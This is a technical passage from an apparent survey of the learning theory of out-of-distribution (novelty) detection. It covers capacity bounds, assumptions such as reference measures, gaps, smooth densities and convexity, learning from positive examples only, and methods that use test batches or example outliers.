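The theorem concerns what the class must contain, and does not imply that a learner with a large class will succeed. If a sample contains three of ten possible inputs, 128 functions in the full class accept all three. One of them, accept-all, fits the training data perfectly but also accepts every novel input. The memorising detector succeeds because it accepts only the inputs in the sample, and the learner still has to choose it over the alternatives.

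The journal version has a similar result for AUC, where a learner returns a ranking of inputs from most to least normal. Fang and colleagues assume that for each input, some ranking function in the class puts it strictly below all others. On a finite space, the class is then learnable over the separable domains if and only if, for each of those domains, it has a ranking that puts every normal input above every novel one. Fewer functions can be enough, because cutting one ranking off at different points yields several detectors. With ten inputs, though, the class still needs at least 252 rankings, because there are 252 ways to choose five inputs as normal and each ranking has only one set of five at the top.

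The exact figure of $2^m - 1$ for detectors depends on requiring excess risk to fall to zero. With a million inputs, the lower bound on the excess risk from a single missing function is only one in a million. If the reject-all function is available, a learner can come arbitrarily close to that bound, and an excess risk that small would not matter in any application. The learner memorises as before, and whenever it would have to return the missing function, it changes the answer for one randomly chosen input.

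A small class is not enough even if we allow a small worst-case excess risk of up to $\varepsilon$. The earlier counting argument applies to any function $h'$ other than reject-all, whether or not $H$ contains it. On the domains built from $h'$, the learner's ID risk and each of its OOD risks must be at most $\varepsilon$, so its detector disagrees with $h'$ on at most $\varepsilon m$ inputs on average. $H$ must therefore contain a function that differs from $h'$ on at most $\varepsilon m$ inputs.

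With ten inputs and a tolerance of 10%, each function in $H$ can stand in for itself and the ten functions that differ from it on one input, so covering 1,023 functions takes at least 93. With a million inputs and a tolerance of 1%, each function can stand in for all those that differ from it on up to 10,000 inputs. There are at most about $2^{81{,}000}$ of these, so the class still needs at least about $2^{919{,}000}$ functions. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which limits how many functions a class of given VC dimension can have, its VC dimension must be above 330,000. Tolerating a 1% error on a million inputs can reduce the required VC dimension by at most about two thirds.

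## Assumptions about the data that make small classes sufficient

The capacity theorem requires so many functions because the separable domains include every way of dividing the inputs into normal and novel ones. Fang and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no class of finite VC dimension is learnable over all separable domains when the input space is infinite.

Most real tasks are less varied than the distribution-agnostic setting allows. The normal temperatures of a machine usually form one range or a few, so its designer doesn't need detectors for arbitrary sets of temperatures. But a small class that contains the right detector only helps if the learner can find that detector, and many detectors may fit the normal data equally well. An assumption about the data therefore has to reduce the number of possible domains and also give the learner a way to choose among these detectors.

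### Rejecting as much as possible

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Normal inputs are uniform on [0.2, 0.7], and novel inputs are uniform on the rest of [0, 1]. The hypothesis class has one function for each interval, which accepts the numbers inside the interval and rejects those outside. The class has VC dimension 2.

Many intervals contain all the training examples, including all of [0, 1], but using that one would detect no out-of-distribution points. A sensible rule is to choose the shortest interval, from the smallest example to the largest, because it rejects the most of [0, 1].

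Both ends of the interval lie in the normal range, so it never accepts a novel input. It rejects a normal input only when that input is smaller or larger than every training example. The new input and the $n$ examples are $n+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, so the new one is the smallest with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the largest with the same probability. The expected ID risk is therefore $2/(n+1)$, or 2% with 99 examples. In about 4% of training sets of that size, the interval misses more than 5% of normal inputs. The memorising detector would reject essentially all new normal inputs, because two draws from a continuous range almost never coincide.

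Theorem 12 of Fang and colleagues generalises this rule using a reference measure $\mu$, which assigns a size to each region of the input space, as length does on a line. The total size must be finite, and we can take it to be 1. The theorem assumes that, for some fixed number $b$, an equal mixture of the ID and OOD distributions has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ relative to $\mu$. In the interval example, the mixture is uniform on [0, 1], so $b = 1$.

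The learner draws a sample of reference points from $\mu$. It then returns the function in the class that rejects the most reference points while still accepting every training example. If the class has finite VC dimension and every domain is realizable, this learner succeeds, and its error falls almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With several normal classes, the theorem uses the Natarajan dimension, the multi-class counterpart of the VC dimension, instead.

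The proof is easiest to follow if the learner can measure $\mu$ exactly. Let $G$ be the region that the perfect detector accepts and $A$ the region that the learned detector $h$ accepts. Inside $G$ there are no novel inputs, so the ID density there is at least $2/b$, and

$$\mu(G \setminus A) \le \tfrac{b}{2}\, R_{\text{in}}(h).$$

The perfect detector also accepts every training example, and the learner chose $A$ as the smallest region that does so. Hence $\mu(A) \le \mu(G)$, which means that the part of $A$ outside $G$ is no larger than the part of $G$ outside $A$. The OOD density is at most $2b$, so

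$$R_{\text{out}}(h) \le 2b\,\mu(A \setminus G) \le 2b\,\mu(G \setminus A) \le b^2 R_{\text{in}}(h).$$

The ID risk thus limits the OOD risk, and the learner can estimate only the ID risk. When the VC dimension is finite, any function that accepts a large enough set of training examples has a low ID risk and therefore a low OOD risk. The guarantee weakens quickly as $b$ grows. With $b = 3$, the OOD risk may be nine times the ID risk.

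Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUC in Theorem 13. The learner picks a ranking and a cut-off that put every training example above the cut-off and as many reference points as possible below it.

### When the rule picks the wrong detector

The interval rule fails when novel inputs lie between two normal regions. Suppose the normal inputs are spread evenly over [0.2, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.7], and the novel inputs fill the rest of [0, 1]. The smallest interval containing the examples also contains the gap from 0.4 to 0.5. A sixth of the novel inputs lie in that gap, so the OOD risk approaches one sixth as the sample grows. If all the novel inputs were in the gap, the OOD risk would approach 1.

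More data cannot help, because no interval accepts both normal regions and rejects the gap, so the domain is not realizable with single intervals. The class of unions of two intervals, with VC dimension 4, contains the perfect detector. The smallest such union covering the data leaves out the widest gap between neighbouring examples. With 99 examples, this is almost always the true gap, and the expected ID risk is about 4%, twice that of the single interval, because the union has four endpoints instead of two.

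A class that is too large also causes errors. If the learner may use three intervals when there are only two normal regions, it excludes the next widest gap between training examples, which contains roughly another 5% of normal inputs. With no limit on the number of intervals, the smallest union containing the training examples is the examples themselves, so the rule becomes the memorising detector and rejects nearly everything new. The standard advice to keep the class as small as the problem allows applies again here.

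The density bounds matter as well as the class. Suppose again that the machine's only possible detectors are an upper alarm at 60 degrees and a lower alarm at 40. If the reference measure is uniform from 0 to 200 degrees, the upper alarm rejects 70% of it and the lower alarm 20%. Both accept all the normal readings, so the learner always returns the upper alarm because it rejects more. If the machine's only fault is freezing, the upper alarm misses every fault, although the lower alarm would be a perfect detector.

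The lower bound on density excludes this case because it requires normal or novel readings throughout the range from 0 to 200, and a machine that only freezes produces none above 60. If the reference measure were uniform from 0 to 60 instead, the same learner would return the lower alarm and catch every fault. The designer has to decide where faults can occur before the learner can choose correctly.

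The upper bound prevents novel inputs from concentrating in a region too small for the training data to reveal. Garov and Chaudhuri show that without some restriction of this kind, finite VC dimension and realizability are not enough. Their counterexample uses functions that each reject a single number in [0, 1], a class of VC dimension 1. The novel input is always the same number, and the normal inputs cover everything except a tiny gap around it. No fixed number of normal examples can reveal every such gap. The counterexample disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

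### What a fixed network needs

Theorem 16 of Fang and colleagues applies these ideas to fully connected neural networks, including detectors that threshold a score computed from a network's outputs. It assumes that there is one normal class, that densities are bounded as in Theorem 12, and that some function in the hypothesis class attains the lowest risk on each domain. Under these assumptions, learnability, realizability, the linear condition and compatibility are equivalent.

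A network's hypothesis class includes a detector that accepts every input and one that rejects every input, so the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk in the class are both zero. If the class is learnable, the linear condition makes the lowest mixed risk zero too, so the class contains a perfect detector for each domain. Conversely, a network of fixed size has finite VC dimension, so realizability implies learnability by Theorem 12. The class of a fixed-size network is therefore learnable exactly when it contains a perfect detector for each possible domain.

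How large the network must be still depends on which domains are possible, and bounded densities alone exclude few of them. With ten inputs, a uniform reference measure and $b = 2$, each input's probability in the equal mixture must be between 5% and 20%. The normal inputs together have half the probability, so there must be at least three of them, and the same holds for the novel inputs. This leaves 912 ways to divide the ten inputs into normal and novel. If all of them are possible, a learnable class that contains both constant functions must contain all 912 corresponding detectors, out of 1,024 functions.

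A small class is sufficient in the interval example because we assume that the normal inputs form an interval. The learner can use the reference measure to choose among the intervals, but the measure does not justify restricting the class to them.

### Minimum-volume sets and density levels

Earlier work on anomaly detection used a reference measure in much the same way. The distribution of normal inputs often thins out gradually instead of stopping at a clear boundary, so a detector that must accept every training example may stretch a long way to include one unusual example. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, instead look for the smallest region that contains a chosen share of normal inputs, such as 95%. The one-class support vector machine of Schölkopf and colleagues (2001) also leaves out a limited share of the training examples, and describes the accepted region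 with a kernel, a function that measures similarity between inputs.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that anomalies "are not concentrated". They look for the region where the ID density, relative to a reference measure, exceeds some level $\rho$, and they show how to treat this as ordinary binary classification. The connection follows from the formula for mixed risk. Suppose we use the reference measure as if it were the OOD distribution, with OOD proportion $\alpha$. If $p(x)$ is the ID density, accepting $x$ contributes $\alpha$ to the mixed risk and rejecting it contributes $(1-\alpha)p(x)$. The best detector therefore accepts $x$ when

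$$p(x) > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \rho.$$

Setting $\rho = 1$ amounts to assuming that half the test inputs are OOD, and setting $\rho = 1/9$ to assuming that 10% are. The designer thus supplies an OOD distribution and an OOD proportion, which the training data lack. The learner can then draw artificial anomalies from the reference measure and estimate every function's mixed risk, as a supervised learner does. In *Density Level Detection is Classification*, Steinwart and colleagues use this approach to build a support vector machine for anomaly detection and prove that it converges to the right answer.

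The guarantee applies to the artificial anomalies, and real ones may be different. Even the choice of units can change which points count as anomalies. Suppose a machine makes particles between 0 and 1 millimetre in diameter, with density $2x$ at diameter $x$, so larger diameters are more common. If the reference measure is uniform over diameters, the lowest-density 5% of particles are the smallest ones, below about 0.22 millimetres. If it is uniform over volumes, the lowest-density 5% are the largest ones, above about 0.97 millimetres, because large particles are spread over a much wider range of volumes than small ones and so have a lower density per unit of volume. Even a perfect estimate of the density would therefore not determine which particles to reject.

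### Finitely many normal distributions

A learner doesn't need a reference measure if it has a complete list of the possible ID distributions. Suppose a machine has three operating modes, with normal readings of 20 to 30, 40 to 60 and 70 to 90 degrees, and the distribution of normal readings in each mode is fixed. Any reading outside the current mode's normal range is a fault, and the faults can have any distribution. One function per mode is enough, and a class of three functions has VC dimension at most 1.

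Theorem 11 of Fang and colleagues covers the general case, on a bounded input space. The learner stores a sample from each possible ID distribution, along with a detector prepared in advance for that distribution. It compares its training data with the stored samples using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that one can estimate from samples, and returns the detector for the closest match. The error again falls almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the learner needs more data to tell very similar distributions apart.

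The theorem shows that this is possible exactly when the class satisfies the compatibility condition. The condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single function in the class come arbitrarily close to both the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk for every OOD distribution that may accompany it. The class of two alarms satisfies this condition once it also has a function that accepts only the normal range.

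Fang and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that researchers have only finitely many datasets, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the theorem also requires someone to list all the ID distributions, with a good detector for each, before training starts. The learner then uses the training data only to choose a detector from that list. If a new hospital's scans follow a distribution that is not on the list, the learner returns the detector for the closest one, with no guarantee that it will work.

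### A known gap between normal and novel inputs

Garov and Chaudhuri study assumptions that leave infinitely many ID distributions possible. Their starting point is the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure, which accepts only inputs that cannot be novel given the training sample $S$. In symbols, the accepted region is

$$B(S) = \bigcap_{D \,:\, S \subseteq \text{supp}(D_{\text{in}})} \text{supp}(D_{\text{out}})^c,$$

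where $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are the two distributions of a domain $D$, and the superscript $c$ means everything outside the set. The true domain is one of those in the intersection, so this detector never accepts a novel input. Whether it is any use depends on how many normal inputs it rejects.

Suppose every novel input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every normal one. The procedure accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example, because it must be normal or impossible, and rejects all others, because they could be novel. The accepted region is the union of the balls of radius $\tau$ around the training examples.

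Fang and colleagues use a gap of this kind to define far-OOD detection, and their example benchmarks include handwritten digits paired with textures. They state that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in this setting when the whole input space is closed and bounded. Garov and Chaudhuri's Theorem 5 requires only a known limit on the diameter of the ID support.

The temperature sensor shows how much a gap between normal and novel readings reduces the capacity a detector needs. Suppose readings range from 0 to 100 degrees and the gap is more than one degree. The detector divides the range into 100 one-degree cells and accepts every cell that contains a training example. No cell can contain both normal and novel readings, so the detector never accepts a fault. The argument for the memorising detector applies with cells in place of inputs, so the expected ID risk is at most $100/(en)$, which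 reaches 1% at about 3,700 examples. The class of all unions of these cells has VC dimension 100, although there are infinitely many possible readings.

A much smaller VC dimension would not be enough. One hundred readings spaced 1.01 degrees apart fit in the range, and however they are divided into normal and novel, the two groups have the required gap between them. If the class meets the side conditions of the capacity theorem, the theorem applies to these readings and the VC dimension must be at least 99. In effect, requiring a gap reduces the infinite input space to a finite one, with about as many inputs as there are points that fit in the range at that spacing.

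In high-dimensional spaces, this number can still be enormous. For example, the largest possible distance between two images of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, is 28. Suppose we know that the gap between normal and novel images is 5. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a standard result in coding theory, implies that there are more than $10^{187}$ black-and-white images that are all more than 5 apart. A class that meets the side conditions and is learnable for every such gap domain therefore needs a VC dimension of at least $10^{187}$. A gap makes a small class sufficient only when few well-separated points fit into the space, which could be true of a low-dimensional set of features extracted from the images but not of the raw pixels.

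If the ID support can be arbitrarily wide, no uniform guarantee is possible (Theorem 4). For any sample size $N$, choose $3N$ points more than $\tau$ apart and make a random $2N$ of them normal and the rest novel. The sample contains at most $N$ of the normal points, so at least $N$ normal points remain unseen, and the learner cannot tell them from the $N$ novel ones. Its expected error rate, averaged over the random choice of normal points, is at least the smaller of $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$, or 25% when half the test inputs are OOD.

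Garov and Chaudhuri show that the task is still non-uniformly learnable, meaning that the necessary sample size may depend on the domain (Theorem 3). The learner can first use 461 examples to estimate how widely the normal inputs spread. The ball centred on the first example and reaching to the farthest one contains at least 99% of normal inputs, with about 99% confidence. The learner then calculates how many more examples it needs to cover that ball. It needs more data when the distribution is widely spread, but it eventually stops.

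The learner must know $\tau$ in advance, because it cannot be inferred from normal examples. If $\tau$ is set to one degree but all the faults occur at 60.5 degrees, one training example at 60 makes the detector accept every fault.

### Why these learners can return any subset

Garov and Chaudhuri place no limit on the hypothesis class. Their learners may return any subset of the input space, so the class has infinite VC dimension. A learner that returned an arbitrary function fitting its data could fail with this class, since accept-all always fits. Their learners succeed because the assumption about the domains determines which subset to return. The cell-based temperature detector, for example, only returns one of $2^{100}$ subsets.

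They also state that learnability does not depend on the hypothesis class as long as every domain is realizable. Enlarging such a class does no harm, because the learner can keep returning the same functions, but shrinking it can make uniform learning impossible, as an example with three inputs shows. Suppose normal inputs are nearly always $a$. Either the remaining normal inputs are $b$ and novel ones are $c$, or the other way round. A class with two functions, "accept $a$ and $b$" and "accept $a$ and $c$", contains a perfect detector for each case.

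If the rarer normal input is rare enough, however, the sample will almost certainly contain only $a$. The learner then has to guess between the two functions, and the wrong one accepts every novel input. A learner that can return any subset can instead accept only $a$, which means rejecting the other normal input, but that input almost never occurs. A class that contains only the perfect detectors can therefore be too small for a proper learner, which sometimes needs a cautious function that is not perfect for any domain.

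### Densities that change gradually

Fang and colleagues use the term near-OOD detection for tasks in which normal and novel data have similar content or style. Examples include digits paired with images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 paired with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Some of these pairs may overlap, in which case the impossibility results for overlapping distributions apply. Garov and Chaudhuri consider disjoint supports that may have no minimum gap between them. Instead of a minimum gap, they assume that one of the two densities changes gradually.

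A density $f$ is Hölder continuous if $|f(x) - f(y)| \le C|x-y|^\gamma$ for fixed constants $C$ and $\gamma$. The OOD density is zero at every normal input, so if it is Hölder continuous, it is at most $Cr^\gamma$ within a distance $r$ of a normal input. Few novel inputs are therefore close to normal ones, and the learner can divide the space into small cells and accept inputs in the cells that contain a training example. Unlike the procedure for a known gap, this learner may accept some novel inputs, but smaller cells reduce the share it accepts.

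Suppose normal readings go up to 60 degrees and the density of faults rises from zero at 60 to a peak at 70, with a slope of 0.01 per degree, then falls back to zero at 80. A detector that accepts readings up to 61 accepts only 0.5% of faults. In the earlier case, where every fault was at 60.5, the same detector accepted them all.

If the ID density changes gradually, normal inputs are rare near novel ones. The learner counts the training examples in each cell and accepts only the cells with enough of them. It rejects some normal inputs from sparse regions, but it also rejects the cells where novel inputs could be.

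Both learners have a uniform guarantee if the ID support has a known maximum diameter (Theorem 7) and a non-uniform one otherwise (Theorem 6). They need to know $C$ and $\gamma$, and the number of cells again grows exponentially with the dimension. The assumption also excludes some easy problems. In the first interval example, the smallest interval works well, but both densities jump at 0.2 and 0.7, so neither is Hölder continuous. The Gaussian distribution, which Garov and Chaudhuri mention as having a suitable density, gives positive density to every input, so no OOD distribution can have a support disjoint from the Gaussian's.

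### Convex normal regions

A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of the training examples is the smallest convex region containing them. If the ID support is convex, it must contain this hull, but an input outside the hull could be novel. The Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure therefore returns the hull.

On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest. The earlier calculation did not require the normal inputs to be uniformly distributed, so the expected ID risk is at most $2/(n+1)$ for every ID distribution. No reference measure is necessary, because convexity rules out novel inputs between normal ones.

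In two or more dimensions, convexity is not enough. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample is a disc with nearly all its normal inputs on the boundary. Suppose 99% are uniform on the circle and 1% are uniform inside it. The convex hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the training examples, so it rejects at least 99% of new normal inputs.

No other learner can solve this problem (Theorem 8). Between two neighbouring examples on the circle, the normal inputs may continue along the arc, or the ID region may have a straight edge with a novel input just beyond it. Both regions are convex and fit the sample. For any learner, some domain of this kind gives an expected error rate arbitrarily close to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ or higher, which is 25% when half the test inputs are OOD. Even non-uniform learning is therefore impossible.

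The task becomes non-uniformly learnable if the ID distribution also has a density (Theorem 9). The boundary of a convex region has zero volume, so under a density it has probability zero, and the hull eventually covers nearly all normal inputs. If the normal inputs are uniform on a disc, the hull of 1,000 examples misses about 3% of those inputs, according to a classical formula of Rényi and Sulanke.

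There is still no uniform guarantee (Theorem 10), because a density can put nearly all the normal inputs in a very thin ring just inside the circle. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses small discs around the corners of a regular polygon, which can have as many corners as necessary. Any selection of these discs can contain nearly all the normal inputs while the others contain the novel ones. Convex regions in the plane have infinite VC dimension for the same reason, since a convex region can include any selection of points on a circle and leave out the rest.

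Axis-aligned boxes are also convex, but they form a much smaller class. In $d$ dimensions their VC dimension is $2d$, and the smallest box containing the sample has an expected ID risk of at most $2d/(n+1)$. With 784-pixel images and 60,000 training examples, this bound is about 2.6%. The bound holds for any normal data, but the box rejects every novel image only if the normal images fill a box that contains no novel images.

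The table lists the learner and the guarantee for each assumption. Every row after the second also includes the assumption that the ID and OOD supports are disjoint.

| Assumption | Learner | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Known reference measure, bounded densities, and a realizable class of finite VC dimension | Accept all training examples and reject as much of the reference measure as possible | Uniform |
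| Finitely many known ID distributions, bounded input space, and a compatible class | Find the closest ID distribution and return the detector prepared for it | Uniform |
| Known minimum gap between supports | Accept inputs close to a training example | Uniform if the ID support has a known maximum diameter, otherwise non-uniform |
| OOD density is Hölder continuous with known constants | Accept small cells that contain a training example | Uniform if the ID support has a known maximum diameter, otherwise non-uniform |
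| ID density is Hölder continuous with known constants | Accept small cells that contain enough training examples | Uniform if the ID support has a known maximum diameter, otherwise non-uniform |
| Convex ID support on a line | Accept the interval from the smallest example to the largest | Uniform |
| Convex ID support in two or more dimensions | No learner works for all such domains | None |
| Convex ID support in two or more dimensions, and the ID distribution has a density | Accept the convex hull of the training examples | Non-uniform only |

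## What changes when the target is in the class or more data are available

The assumptions so far limit where normal and novel inputs can occur, whichever hypothesis class the learner uses. In the older theory of learning from only positive examples, the limit depends on the class. This theory assumes that some function in the class, called the target, separates normal inputs from novel ones without error. Leslie Valiant described the motivation in 1984, the year he introduced PAC learning, writing that one can reasonably discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants but "may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants".

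Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, give a modern definition of positive-only learning. A distribution $D$ covers all inputs, both normal and novel. The learner sees only examples that the target accepts, but its error is measured over all of $D$. One algorithm and one sample size must work for every target in the class and every $D$. The learner doesn't know the OOD proportion, which is the share of $D$ that the target rejects. The guarantee is as strict in these respects as the one Fang and colleagues require, but it covers only domains for which the class contains a perfect detector.

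The class that contains only accept-all and reject-all fails in the agnostic setting because neither function is right when $a$ is normal and $b$ is novel. In the positive-only setting, that domain cannot occur because its target is not in the class. The target cannot be reject-all either, since there would be no normal inputs to train on. It must be accept-all, so the learner returns that function and makes no errors. Two functions are therefore enough for any number of inputs, whereas the capacity theorem requires $2^m - 1$.

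A learner cannot confirm from normal examples that the target is in the class. If the machine's faults occur at low temperatures, a learner with the class of thresholds still fits every training example, so it cannot tell that the target is outside the class.

### Identification from positive examples

The earliest results concern languages, meaning sets of strings. In 1967 E. Mark Gold described a game in which an opponent picks a language from a known collection and lists its strings in any order, possibly with repetitions, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a language. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right one, even if it cannot detect that they have settled.

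Some simple collections make this impossible. Suppose the collection contains every finite set of positive whole numbers and the set of all positive whole numbers. The opponent repeats 1 until the learner guesses $\{1\}$, which it must do eventually because $\{1\}$ could be the target. The opponent then lists 1 and 2 until the learner guesses $\{1, 2\}$, then adds 3, and so on. The full list contains every positive whole number, so the target is the infinite set, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

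Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that, leaving aside limits on computation, a learner can succeed if and only if every language $L$ in the collection has a finite subset $T$ such that no proper subset of $L$ in the collection contains $T$. Once the learner has seen all of $T$, it can guess $L$ without the risk that a smaller language inside $L$ also fits the data. In the collection above, the infinite set has no such $T$, because every finite subset is itself a language in the collection.

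On a finite input space, every class meets Angluin's condition, since $T$ can be the whole of $L$. Gold's criterion therefore requires no capacity beyond the target itself. But it doesn't limit how long learning takes. A learner may need to wait for a very rare normal input, and its guess may be badly wrong until that input appears.

### Closure under intersection

In *Some Results on Learning*, Natarajan (1989) asked when a limited number of random positive examples is enough for a learner that must return a function from the class and never accept a novel input. The inputs are binary strings of length at most $n$, and the number of examples may grow only polynomially with $n$ and the required accuracy.

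He proved that this is possible exactly when the logarithm of the number of functions in the class grows at most polynomially with $n$ and the class is closed under intersection. Closure under intersection means that if two functions in the class accept some of the same inputs, the class also contains the function that accepts exactly those shared inputs.

The learner returns the smallest function in the class that accepts the whole sample. Closure under intersection guarantees that there is one. It never accepts a novel input, because the target also accepts the whole sample and so cannot be smaller. For a class of $|H|$ functions, Natarajan's argument gives an error of at most $1/k$, with probability at least $1 - 1/k$, after

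$$k\,(\ln |H| + \ln k)$$

examples. On ten inputs arranged in a row, there are 55 intervals, and adding reject-all makes a class of 56 functions. An error of at most 1% with 99% confidence then takes 863 examples.

To see why closure under intersection is necessary, suppose the class contains two overlapping functions $f$ and $g$ but not their intersection. Let the normal inputs be uniform over the overlap. The target could be $f$ or $g$, so the learner must return a function that accepts only inputs that both $f$ and $g$ accept. If the required error is small enough, the function must also accept every input in the overlap, so it must be the intersection, which the class lacks.

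The capacity theorem rests on a similar argument, in which the missing function is the only good answer for one domain. Because the theorem covers every separable domain, that function can be anything except reject-all. In Natarajan's setting, it can only be an intersection of functions already in the class.

### Allowing a few novel inputs

Natarajan conjectured that closure under intersection remains necessary even if the learner may accept a small share of novel inputs. Ben-David and colleagues disproved this in June 2026. In their counterexample, the inputs are the positive whole numbers. One function accepts only 1, another accepts only 2, and for each $i \ge 3$ there is a function that accepts only 1, 2 and $i$. The class has no function that accepts only 1 and 2.

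Suppose a large sample contains both 1s and 2s but nothing else. The target must accept some third number, which is probably rare, and the learner cannot identify it from the sample. The learner can choose $i$ at random from 100 candidates and return the function that accepts 1, 2 and $i$. Any particular novel input then has at most a 1% chance of being accepted, so the expected OOD risk is at most 1%. Using more candidates lowers this bound.

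Their general condition for this trick to work is uniform exterior separability. Given a sample, call an input exterior if at least one function in the class accepts the whole sample but rejects that input. For every tolerance $\eta$, there must be a number $M$ such that, for any sample, the learner can list $M$ functions that each accept the whole sample, with at most a fraction $\eta$ of them accepting any given exterior input. A class is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension.

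The learner picks a function from the list at random. Finite VC dimension keeps the ID risk low, because any function in the class that accepts a large enough sample also accepts most other normal inputs. The target rejects every novel input, so every novel input is exterior and the expected OOD risk is at most $\eta$. Conversely, suppose a domain puts half its probability on a single exterior input and spreads the rest evenly over the sample. The learner receives only the sample, which doesn't show which exterior input is the novel one, so it must almost always reject each input that could be.

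A class can have finite VC dimension and still not be learnable. One such class, with VC dimension 1, contains for each $a \ge 3$ the function that accepts 1, 2 and every number from $a$ upwards. If the sample contains only 1s and 2s, the learner can choose a large $a$, but however it randomises, it still accepts sufficiently large numbers with probability close to 1. Adding the function that accepts only 1 and 2 makes the class learnable.

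Randomising doesn't help on a finite input space either. Suppose the class lacks the function that accepts exactly the non-exterior inputs. Then every function that accepts the sample also accepts at least one exterior input. With $m$ inputs, the learner must accept some particular exterior input with probability at least $1/m$, so the condition fails for any $\eta < 1/m$. On the finite spaces of the capacity theorem, the characterisation therefore reduces to closure under intersection.

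Closing a class under intersection can still make it very large. For example, a class on ten inputs might consist of one function that accepts every input and ten that each reject a single input. Intersections of these eleven functions can reject any set of inputs, so any class that contains them and is closed under intersection must have at least 1,023 functions. Assuming that the target is one of these eleven functions does not reduce the capacity a proper learner needs.

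A learner that may return functions outside the class can return intersections that the class lacks. In the earlier three-input example, it could accept only $a$. Ben-David and colleagues use a class of the same form to prove that proper learners, which must return a function from the class, are weaker in this setting.

In general, a class is learnable with unrestricted output if and only if the finite intersections of its functions have finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues credit this result to a 1989 thesis by Mihaly Gereb-Graus. The condition limits how rich the class can be, whereas the capacity theorem sets a minimum. It also explains Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, in which each function rejects a single number. Intersections of those functions can reject any finite set of numbers, so they have infinite VC dimension. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, but their intersections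 include all convex polygons and so also have infinite VC dimension. Neither class can be learned from positive examples alone.

### Unlabelled test inputs

Sometimes the learner can use the test inputs before it classifies them. For example, a hospital could collect a month of scans and then check the whole batch for unfamiliar ones. Nobody has labelled the scans as normal or novel, but they contain information that the training data lack.

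Unlike the training sample, a batch of test inputs depends on the OOD proportion $\alpha$, so the linear condition is no longer necessary. In the two-input example, the share of $b$ in the batch estimates $\alpha$. The learner can return accept-all if that share is below one half and reject-all if it is above.

On a finite input space, a similar method works for every class. The learner labels each input in the test batch as normal if it also occurs in the training sample, and as novel otherwise. It then returns the function in its class that makes the fewest errors on the labelled batch. On a separable domain, the only mislabelled inputs are normal ones that do not occur in the training sample. As the training sample and test batch grow, the excess risk falls to zero at the same rate for all separable domains. The capacity requirement therefore disappears, although a small class may still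 contain no good detector.

Exact matches are too rare for this to work with images. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for large input spaces that requires only finite VC dimension and a target in the class. In PQ learning, the classification task it studies, the learner receives labelled examples from a distribution $P$ and unlabelled ones from an arbitrary distribution $Q$, and returns a classifier that may abstain on some inputs. The classifier must abstain rarely on inputs from $P$ and make few errors on inputs from $Q$.

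The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples. It then looks for another function in the class that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. When the search fails, $h$ must be right on nearly all the remaining test inputs, because otherwise the target would be such a function. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from $P$.

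With $n$ labelled examples, $n$ unlabelled ones and a class of VC dimension $d$, the guarantee uses the quantity

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner abstains on at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from $P$ and errs on at most a fraction $2\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from $Q$. For $d = 1$, a million examples of each kind and 99% confidence, these limits are about 1.1% and 2.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues show that error on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable for some classes, whereas ordinary learning with a target in the class has error of roughly $d/n$.

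For novelty detection, every training label is "normal", and the detector rejects an input if the classifier labels it novel or abstains. This works for the class of functions that each reject one number, if we store the numbers to a fixed precision. When a novel number keeps recurring in the test batch, the function that rejects it agrees with every training example but disagrees with the function that accepts everything on many test inputs. Rejectron finds the function that rejects the number, and so rejects the number too.

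The error limit applies to all test inputs, so if only 1% of them are novel, a detector can accept every novel input and still meet a 2.2% limit. The method also needs a large batch of test inputs, and the correct label of an input must not change between training and testing. The guarantee weakens if no function in the class is error-free. If the best function has an error rate of $\eta$ on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the abstention rate on $P$ and the error rate on $Q$ are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is about 3.5% when $\eta$ is 1%.

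Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea with classifiers trained on 56,000 handwritten lower-case letters. They built one test set that was half upper-case letters and another that was half near-copies of a few letters the classifier got wrong. A simple version of their method trains a second model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and abstains on the inputs that look most like test inputs. At a suitable cut-off, it made few errors and few unnecessary abstentions on both test sets. SelectiveNet, which decides when to abstain without seeing test inputs, had an error rate of 0.81% on the upper-case set but failed on the near-copies.

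### Example OOD data

Another option is to show the learner some outliers during training. In outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced, a network trains on normal data and a large, varied collection of other data. It learns to make confident predictions on normal inputs and uncertain ones on outliers, so its confidence can serve as a detection score.

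If the outliers come from the same OOD distribution as the novel test inputs, the learner can estimate both the ID risk and the OOD risk of every function, but $\alpha$ is still unknown. So the linear condition is still necessary, and the class containing only accept-all and reject-all still fails.

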